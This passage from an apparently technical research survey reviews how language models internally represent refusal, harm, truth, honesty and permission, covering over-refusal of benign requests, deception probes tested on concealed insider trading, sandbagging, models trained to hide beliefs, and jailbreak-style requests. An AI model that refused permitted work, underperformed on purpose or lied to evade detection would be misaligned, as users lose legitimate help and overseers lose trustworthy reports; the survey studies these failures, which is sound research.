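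Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds no direction that controls refusal in an OLMo base model, but does find one after supervised fine-tuning. This direction stays nearly the same through later training stages. However, the base model hardly refused anything, so there was little refusal for a direction to control.

### What refusal draws on

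To compare refusal with condemnation, Reblitz-Richardson computed a third direction from the difference between activations before approving moral verdicts and activations before disapproving ones. At the token before the reply, this direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions in OLMo-3, so random directions there often overlap. About three in ten random pairs would have a cosine below 0.10. The result therefore shows no detectable link between refusing and condemning, but it doesn't establish that the model represents them separately.

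An intervention gives better evidence. The copying test that Reblitz-Richardson used to count the directions behind moral judgment also measured refusal.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses a signal of harm and little other moral content.

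This is plausible but far from settled. The main test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication. The interval for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39), and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The harm direction also explains only about a third of the effect on refusal. The test measures movement along an internal refusal direction, and it can't show much about actual refusals because OLMo-3 rarely refused requests of this sort, doing so about 17% of the time at the highest severity.

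Another experiment on the same model suggests that moral judgment does affect refusal. Ablating the direction for moral verdicts raised the number of refusals on 100 harmful requests from 62 to 74, and no request changed from refusal to acceptance. Ablating five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgment could normally influence refusal, or the ablated direction could happen to lie close to something else that controls refusal.

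The results were different in Llama-3.1-8B. In a similar copying test at layer 12, moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone transferred 59% of the effect on refusal. Interfering with refusal also reduced the accuracy of Llama's moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas random interventions left it at 75%. In OLMo-3, interfering with refusal hardly changed moral judgment. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell between the two, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports only correlational evidence, in which refusal is more closely linked to harm than to the rest of the moral subspace.

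The harm signal may have little to do with the moral subspace. In GPT-OSS, the projection of the harm direction onto that subspace has a length of 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the harm direction's squared length. This makes some sense, because the moral subspace comes from stories and statements about conduct, while the harm direction comes from requests for help, and a request for a dangerous recipe need not describe anyone behaving badly.

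### Mistaken refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, the activations for these wrongly refused requests were closer to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful ones until just before the reply. This suggests that the refusals did not come from misclassifying the requests as harmful.

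Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly refused. They placed ordinary, sensitive and harmful texts inside tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. In the middle layers, activations clustered mainly by task, and the wrongly refused requests fell within their own task's cluster, near the requests that the model answered.

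The task also had a large effect on whether the model refused. In a larger set with twelve tasks, the model wrongly refused 37% of benign requests for translation and 24% of those for keywords, but under 2% of those to label parts of speech or shuffle words. Some of this variation may come from differences in the texts, but a detector that responded only to alarming content would probably not produce such large gaps.

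Maskey and colleagues argue that correct refusals share one direction, while mistaken refusals need a subspace that depends on the task. For each kind of refusal, they measured how much of the set of task directions a single best direction captures.

| Model | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

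Only Llama shows a clear difference, and its original five-task experiment had just 48 mistaken refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation. The two kinds of refusal may also differ for a simpler reason. Maskey and colleagues compared both with harmless requests that the model answered. Correctly refused requests differ from those in being harmful as well as in being refused, so the harm could account for much of the common direction.

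The difference still matters in practice. A correction tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals in the Llama test, but correct refusals also fell from 65% to 30%, so the two kinds of refusal were not fully independent despite having separate directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy are more similar to one another than to refusals based on a missing ability or an unclear request. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. These results fit the idea that the directions are distinct but share a part, though here the shared part concerns the model's behaviour rather than its judgement of what is wrong.

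### Training refusal to follow harm

If a model can register harm without refusing, developers might train it so that the two rise together. Chua and colleagues do this by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of a request and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation just before the reply and the refusal direction. The penalties for harmful and harmless requests are

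$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target value. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harm score of 0.6 but a refusal score of 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal score. Chua and colleagues apply a similar penalty to the model's replies, reward explicit refusals of harmful requests, and add a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

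The result was tested on harmful requests written to get past a model's safety training, and on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coupled training | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
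| Qwen2.5-7B, coupled training | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Reducing mistakes in both directions is impressive, since ordinary refusal training on the same data more than doubled Llama's mistaken refusals. But on a second test of mistaken refusals, the coupled Llama model wrongly refused slightly more requests than the original, 8.1% compared with 7.4%. The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because the term that protects answers to harmless requests could account for much of the improvement on XSTest.

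The name "coupling" may also overstate what the penalty does. The penalty adds a harm term and a refusal term, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on harm. After training, the harm and refusal directions became more similar in the layers that the penalty targeted and in later ones. This could mean that harm now causes refusal, or only that the two occur together more consistently. Steering the trained model along the harm direction and checking whether this triggers refusal more readily than it did before training would help distinguish these explanations.

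The method also depends on the model representing a request as harmful. For one class of requests that the models represented as almost entirely benign, the share that Llama answered fell only from 35% to 29%.

Reblitz-Richardson proposes training refusal to draw on the wider moral content that already informs a model's judgments. Nobody has shown that this would improve refusals, and it could create a new kind of mistake. A model whose refusals followed moral disapproval in general might refuse to answer a harmless question about the partner's diary because reading the diary was wrong.

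## Is honesty represented apart from truth?

Honesty is as easy to confuse with its neighbours as harm is. Studies of truth, lying, deception and honesty measure at least four different things:

- whether a statement is true
- whether the model holds it true
- whether the model is trying to mislead someone
- whether a text is about honesty, as a virtue that people show or lack

Here, a model "holds a statement true" if it would assert the statement when the prompt gives it no reason to say otherwise. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) check this by asking the model the same question five times while it acts as an ordinary assistant. Any two of the four can differ.

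| Pair | Sentence | How they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| True / held true | "The poet was born in 1871," from a model that learned the wrong year | False, but the model holds it true |
| True / misleading | "No customer has complained," about a product nobody has bought yet | True, but meant to mislead |
| Held true / misleading | "The Earth is flat," from a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request | Not held true, but not meant to mislead |
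| True / about honesty | "Paris is in France" | True, but not about honesty |
| Held true / about honesty | "Young George Washington owned up to cutting down the cherry tree" | About honesty, but a model that knows the legend doesn't hold it true |
| Misleading / about honesty | "The brakes are fine," from a model hiding a defect | Meant to mislead, but not about honesty |

Most test data vary several of these at once. In one example that Bajwa and Poesio use, an AI salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The shirt is polyester in one version and cotton in the other, where the AI gets a reward for making the sale. The reply is identical in both, so a probe can't detect the lie from its wording. But the versions differ in what is true, what the model has reason to believe and what its motive is, and a successful probe could be detecting any of these.

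### Truth directions and an honesty direction

Early work on truth directions dealt only with facts. Marks and Tegmark used short statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and deliberately left out deception and compliance. They count it as compliance when a model says Paris is in Egypt because someone asked for a wrong answer.

In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction that did so for the negated versions of those statements. One possible reason is that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it is not, so a strong association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

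Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, resolved this with a two-dimensional subspace. A simple way to write the idea is

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,(g + \pi q)$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $\pi$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $g$ is a general truth direction, while $q$ is a polarity direction, along which true and false swap sides when the statement is negated. Plain statements then separate along $g+q$ and negated ones along $g-q$. If $g$ and $q$ are at right angles,

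$$\cos(g+q,\;g-q) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert q\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

This is close to −1 when $q$ is much longer, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when $g$ is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from the early to the late layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

Training on plain and negated statements together cancels $q$. When Marks and Tegmark trained on both, their difference-in-means vector also became better at making the 70-billion-parameter model accept false statements, and its score rose from 0.58 to 0.81. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies. The failure on negated statements therefore came from one-sided training data and was poor evidence against a general truth direction.

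*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, looked for a direction for honesty rather than truth. As von Klinski and colleagues describe the design, each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. The honesty direction is the main direction of the differences between the two sets of activations. The statement is the same both times, so its truth can't produce the direction. The direction reflects whatever the instruction changes, which could be an intention to mislead, a role the model is playing, or just different words in the prompt.

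### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this contrast to build a detector for strategic deception (deception in pursuit of a goal). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a statement, and a linear probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe learns from partial statements such as "The blue whale is the…", which could still turn out true or false.

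The probe scored above 0.96 (0.5 is chance) at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

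Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive, but probes that mostly respond to the wording of the instructions would produce the same pattern. Noël's directions for whether a model is being tested also depended heavily on wording.

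With the original instructions, the average score over ten sets of replies was 0.69. On one set, where prompts pressure the model to deny facts it knows, the score was 0.37, so the probe tended to mistake honest replies for deceptive ones. In one example, the prompt tells the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answers truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

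### Honesty or obedience

von Klinski and colleagues tested this suspicion. Three models played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. This gave 8,916 responses. The table shows how well several probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe's training contrasts | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Obedience test |
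|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or for deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

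The first column of scores overstates how well the probes work, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary one. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. The next column gives the scores with that cue removed.

In the obedience test, the prompt contains a sum and an instruction to give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A score of 0.07 means the probe rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the correct one 93% of the time.

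Some low scores in the character column are not failures, because von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the ordinary assistant as a lie, even when it fits the role. A probe for the intention to mislead should not flag a flat-earther character that the user asked for. The obedience scores are harder to excuse, because putting a wrong sum in the right brackets does not make it honest.

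The probe in the last row comes from von Klinski and colleagues. It was trained on factual labels, so it is best described as a probe for truth regardless of obedience. It would presumably classify a true but misleading statement as honest.

The same data can't separate what is true from what the model believes, because von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Cooney and colleagues filter their questions in a similar way. This is sensible because a model that is merely mistaken isn't lying, but it means that truth and belief always coincide in the data. Lu and colleagues' alphabetical claims are a partial exception, because scores in two weaker models followed the models' answers more than the facts.

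Role-play separates a model's statements from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 15 historical characters. They used a truth probe to score false statements that each character would have believed, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that an aether carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model to speak as the character raised the score of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. A direction separating what the character would and wouldn't endorse was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

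Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. It raised the probe scores of false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. A more thorough method of character training had an intermediate effect on probe scores, but the model defended its claims as firmly as it did under emergent misalignment. So two models can make equally false claims even when their truth representations have shifted by different amounts.

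That representation isn't always stable, though. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. *Representations in Motion* (2026) finds that when a model is instructed to lie, the direction separating true from false statements rotates in the middle layers. A fixed probe would then misclassify statements even if the new direction still separated true from false perfectly.

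### From instructed lies to unprompted ones

Most deception data come from models that researchers told to lie, but the lies that matter in practice are mostly spontaneous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out, and others only gave it a motive to deceive. Another model classified the replies to the motive-only prompts as honest or deceptive.

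The directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes transferred in both directions, but not equally well:

| Training data | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89% |
| Unprompted lies | 98% | 93% |

Probes trained on unprompted lies may do better because the honest and deceptive replies in their training data follow the same kind of prompt, so the instruction can't serve as a cue. Probes trained on instructed lies did much worse when they also had to name the type of deception. They correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions.

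It is less clear whether any of these probes detects an intention. Just before the reply began, a probe predicted unprompted lies with only 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The model may not have settled on lying by then, or whether it lies may depend on the random choice of words. Since the prompt states the relevant fact, a probe on the reply could succeed by detecting that the reply contradicts or omits something the model has just read.

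Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models wrote the belief in their reasoning and denied it in their replies. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' had a median accuracy of 85% on prompted lies, but only 52% on the lies the models were trained to tell. Its ranking score fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a misplaced threshold explains part of the drop. The accuracy of a probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%.

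Training doesn't fully explain the first probe's failure, because it was still at chance when a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 85% in the same setting. Denying knowledge may differ from stating a false fact, whether or not the model was told to lie.

Some supposed lies may also be fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to deceive. The paper tested this concern on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Larger and newer models rated most of its scenarios implausible, so a probe that detects no deception in such a scenario could be correct.

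### One direction or several

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides the broadest evidence on the geometry. It trained a separate probe in Llama-3.3-70B on each of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical conduct. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, which fits the overlap between "true" and "good" that Lu and colleagues reported.

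The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, and the paper presents this as proof that a general truth direction exists.

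But that direction can't represent factual truth, because it has to score true statements as honest in one data set and dishonest in another. It might represent how well a statement fits what the prompt calls for, much like the obedience von Klinski and colleagues found. Alternatively, it might be a sum of separate directions that each handle one kind of lie, a possibility the paper raises.

Post-training seems to make a model represent lies told to please the user less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version.

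Natarajan and colleagues found groups among 16 types of deception. The scores of probes for evasion, exaggeration, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85. Those for bluffing, concealment and outright lies formed a looser group, at 0.53. On artificial test data, the probe designed for a given type was among the three best at detecting it for 8 of the 16 types, while chance would give at most 3. Each type seems to combine a shared component with something specific to it, as with the moral foundations.

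Counting directions gives less consistent answers. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly removed a probe's direction and trained another, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. As with harm, the count partly measures how much each removal leaves behind, so it doesn't show that there are 100 kinds of deception. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained models to give wrong answers. The resulting difference in activations lay almost along one line in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but spread over many dimensions in Gemma-2.

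Deception might also occupy narrower regions of activation space than honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) proposes this to explain its finding that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when researchers rephrase the question, sample again or add noise to the activations. If this is right, there may be many small pockets of deception, and a direction that leads into one of them may miss the others.

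Separate representations of several kinds of dishonesty, with a shared component, would explain the uneven transfer better than a single direction does. They would not explain why so many probes fail the obedience test. Those failures suggest that models also represent whether a reply fits its instructions or role. Existing probes seem to mix this with honesty, because the instruction and the honesty of the reply change together in most of their training data.

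### Steering towards honesty

Steering makes models more honest, at least by the usual measure, MASK. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure, so a model can't raise its score by knowing more facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the share of honest answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, improved honesty in six of seven models by spreading the steering over many layers.

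This result suggests that steering affects the link between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. It doesn't show that the direction represents an intention to mislead, because the prompt pressures the model to lie, and steering that made the model less likely to follow instructions would also raise the score. Researchers could check this by steering the model while it follows harmless but unusual instructions.

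Luikham avoids some of this problem by steering on prompts that contain a motive but no instruction to lie. Subtracting the direction derived from instructed fabrication turned 97% of the fabrications on these prompts into honest replies. Random directions of the same strength did the same for 35%, which means many of these lies were easy to disrupt.

Factual accuracy changes much less. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The gains were largest where the right answer was already the more probable one, so steering mostly strengthened the model's existing answers.

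There is little direct evidence about hedging. A model can avoid false statements by being vague, so some studies multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raised this combined score in two small models, using 81 questions both to find the direction and to test it. But the score can rise even as answers become vaguer. If the share of true answers rises from 50% to 70% while the share of informative ones falls from 90% to 80%, the score rises from 45% to 56%. A direction that worked mainly by making answers vaguer would represent caution rather than any of the four targets.

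None of these experiments isolates honesty as a virtue. The ethical statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* include one about telling a jury the correct information, but they mix honesty with other kinds of conduct. A direct test would compute a direction from stories about people who return extra change or pad their expenses, then check whether activations move along it when the model itself lies. The honest and dishonest stories would need to be equally plausible and pleasant, and the lies would need to include some true but misleading statements. Otherwise the direction could transfer because dishonest conduct is unpleasant to read about, or because most lies are false.

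## How fairness and permission are represented

"Permitted" and "fair" are as easy to confuse with related concepts as "honest" is. A permitted act breaks no rule, but it may not be good. Fairness can be the theme of a story, a way of dividing money or a way of treating job applicants, and a model could handle one well and another badly.

### The logic of permission

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, defines permission, prohibition and obligation through one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme. If $O\,p$ means that $p$ is obligatory, then

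$$\text{permitted}(p) = \neg O\,\neg p, \qquad \text{prohibited}(p) = O\,\neg p$$

An act is prohibited if one must refrain from it, and permitted otherwise. If obligations never conflict, every act is obligatory, optional or prohibited, and every obligatory act is permitted. The encyclopedia describes these definitions as natural but open to dispute.

A model could classify many acts as prohibited, optional or obligatory by encoding only approval. If prohibited acts score low, optional ones in the middle and obligatory ones high, two cut-offs separate the three classes. This fails for acts that go beyond duty. In the encyclopedia's example, you have to return a friend's car by noon, but you don't have to buy the friend dinner as well. Most people would probably approve of the dinner more, so an approval scale would place it above returning the car and misclassify it as obligatory.

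Models' answers don't reliably follow the logic of obligation. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can choose the cards that could reveal a broken rule. For the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", the right cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Only three of nine open models chose exactly those two, though the paper presents this item as an example of errors, not as a typical result. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that expressions of obligation made every model it tested more likely to classify a sentence as an obligation. A probe for obligation could therefore be detecting mainly words like "must".

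### Separating the verdict from the style of reasoning

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is the most detailed study of permissive and prohibitive verdicts inside models. Shi independently varied whether a question appealed to a rule or to outcomes and whether the correct verdict was permissive or prohibitive. Rule-based questions began with a phrase such as "Given the social rule that", and outcome-based ones with "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Both then asked whether the action was acceptable. The 720 training questions, 180 for each combination, came from ETHICS and two other collections of everyday moral situations.

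Shi trained two linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, one for style and one for the verdict. The table shows how the projections onto the two probes' directions correlated with the labels and with each other.

| Model | Style direction and style | Style direction and verdict | Verdict direction and verdict | The two directions' projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
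| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi concludes that these models don't place rule-based reasoning and prohibitive verdicts on one scale of strictness. That is plausible, but the near-zero correlations in the last column are partly a result of the design. Style and verdict are uncorrelated in the training questions, so if each probe predicts its own label well and its scores don't depend on the other label, the two probes' scores will be nearly uncorrelated. Given Qwen's other figures, its correlation in that column could not have exceeded about 0.27. As with Lu and colleagues' axes, we also can't infer the angle between the directions from the correlation between scores.

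The style direction seems to depend heavily on the question templates. A classifier that only counts words identified the style of every benchmark test question. On 32 newly written questions, a hand-made list of keywords got 75% right, the probe 59% and the word-counting classifier 50%. Guessing would match or beat the probe's 19 out of 32 about one time in five. Shi also tested the probe on each of the four sources in turn after training it on the other three. Accuracy was at least 90% on three of them but 52% on the deontology part of ETHICS, where both kinds of question begin with the same words.

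The direction also failed to predict which style a model used on neutral prompts (correlation −0.056), although models do vary in style. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models gave more rule-based reasons while working through trolley dilemmas and more outcome-based reasons when explaining their choices afterwards.

The verdict direction is also hard to interpret, because its probe classified every benchmark test question correctly while Qwen's answers were right only 61% of the time. Qwen may have represented correct verdicts that it didn't use, or the probe may have detected some feature of the source texts that correlates with the label. And since every question is about what is acceptable, the direction can't distinguish permission from approval. No part of the study covers whether an act is required.

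### Steering the style changes the verdict

Shi also added the directions to Qwen's activations and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable". On rule-based questions with a permissive answer, the style direction, which carries almost no information about the verdict, raised this score by 2.03, while the verdict direction raised it by 1.11 at the same strength. At a lower strength, the style direction had an average effect of 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. The sign of the effect is uncertain, though, because a table of results by layer gives −1.08 for what appears to be the same intervention.

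Ten pairs of questions were used, and the two questions in each pair shared a scenario but had opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug, and both a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list need it. One question includes a first-come-first-served rule that must be followed, and the other includes the information that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. The question in both cases is whether giving the dose to the 70-year-old is acceptable. Steering along the style direction raised the number of correct answers to the rule-based questions from four to seven. The number of correct answers to the outcome-based questions stayed at eight, although their average score moved 2.61 towards "acceptable".

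Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers to both kinds of question. But Shi also suggests that Qwen may have been too confident about the outcome-based questions for its answers to flip, in which case a general push would produce the same pattern. The result is also based on only three changed answers. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would go the same way one time in four.

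Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect, so Qwen's verdicts don't seem to depend on them. Shi reports that, when applied in sequence, the two directions interfere with each other significantly less than random pairs do. However, the result falls at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, so about eight interfered even less.

All three of Shi's models had been instruction-tuned, and a framing direction that influences verdicts in a tuned model may not do so in the base version. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) found this difference for another kind of framing, in which the same action is described more or less sympathetically. A linear probe could detect the framing in the base model, but the framing representation had no causal effect on that model's judgment. In the instruction-tuned version, the representation did affect the judgment, and its alignment with the judgment was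 8.4 times as large as in the base model.

### A pilot that tested reversal

In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) tried to locate the parts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that make its verdicts permissive or restrictive. They used 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's feedforward outputs at the last token from the other's and added the difference back at ten layers. They measured how far this moved the model's preference from words like "wrong" towards words like "acceptable".

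A shift counted as real if it exceeded a threshold that only 5% of trials passed when the same kind of steering was applied to neutral prompts about topics such as the weather. At strength 1.2, 20.1% of the moral pairs passed this threshold, compared with 3.5% at strength 1.0. The neutral trials used strengths only up to 1.0, so the 20.1% result comes from stronger steering than the threshold was based on. The model already preferred the permissive words for 253 of the 284 prompts, which left little room for improvement, and steering raised the count to 278.

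The results looked much stronger when Liga and Yu changed only the few individual units with the largest differences in two late layers. With five units, a positive push shifted all 284 pairs and a negative push reversed all 284. These shifts are changes in the preference score that exceed a threshold half as high as before. They can't all be changed verdicts, since only 31 prompts were restrictive to begin with.

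The reversal is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Liga and Yu first tested each unit and flipped its sign if a positive push moved the score the wrong way. For a small push $\delta$, a smooth score $f$ changes by roughly

$$f(h+\delta)-f(h) \approx g\cdot\delta, \qquad f(h-\delta)-f(h) \approx -\,g\cdot\delta$$

where $g$ is the slope of the score at $h$. Reversing a small push therefore reverses its effect whatever the units represent. Randomly chosen units with their signs adjusted in the same way would be the natural comparison, and the pilot has none. It shows that small changes in late layers can move the model's preference between words of approval and disapproval, but not that these units represent permission.

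### Testing whether "permitted" means "not prohibited"

There is very little evidence on how language models represent permission. Shi's study and Liga and Yu's pilot both measure approval, and neither tests whether a model's activations preserve the relations between permission, prohibition and obligation.

A direct test could use mundane rules that evoke little moral feeling. Each line below states the same two rules in different words.

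| Guests may use the pool | Guests may not use the pool |
|---|---|
| They are permitted to use it. | They are prohibited from using it. |
| They are not prohibited from using it. | They are not permitted to use it. |
| They are not required to stay out of it. | They are required to stay out of it. |

Researchers would train a probe on the first line only and test it on the other two. A probe that tracks the rule's meaning should get all three lines right, while one that tracks the words "permitted" and "prohibited" should get the second line backwards, much as probes trained on plain factual statements can fail on negated ones. The set should include many rules and synonyms, and people should write at least some of the sentences. Hart (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, found that language models use "must", "should" and "have to" less than human writers do, so a test set written by a model might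 underrepresent ordinary expressions of obligation.

To separate permission from approval, the test would also need prohibited acts people admire, such as feeding a starving cat where the rules forbid it, and permitted acts they dislike, such as mocking a friend's haircut. To separate obligation from approval, it would need both duties, like the car, and acts that go beyond duty, like the dinner. Both should score as permitted on a permission direction, but only the car should score as required on an obligation direction.

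In the last step, researchers could intervene by copying the relevant part of the activation from "not prohibited" into "permitted" and then asking the model whether a guest who swims will get a fine. If the model treats the two as equivalent, the answer should stay the same, whereas copying from "prohibited" should change it. Moving a rule from "prohibited" to "permitted" should also not produce the answer that guests have to swim.

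A small difference between "permitted" and "not prohibited" would not necessarily be a mistake. If a hotel's rules never mention the pool, nobody has prohibited swimming, but nobody has expressly permitted it either. The prompts should say that the rules are complete, and the researchers could separately test cases where the rules don't mention the action.

### Fairness as a subject and as a division

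Fairness has been studied more, but the term has been used with at least three meanings. One is fairness as a moral concern in a text, which Reblitz-Richardson's fairness probe and the moral directions of Yu and colleagues are meant to capture. The near-chance transfer from commonsense morality to justice in ETHICS suggests that even here the label can cover different things.

Fairness can also mean a just division between people. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. The model gave 46.4% on average with no persona, 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. The researchers built a steering vector from sparse autoencoder features that differed between the generous and selfish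 prompts. Adding the vector moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing.

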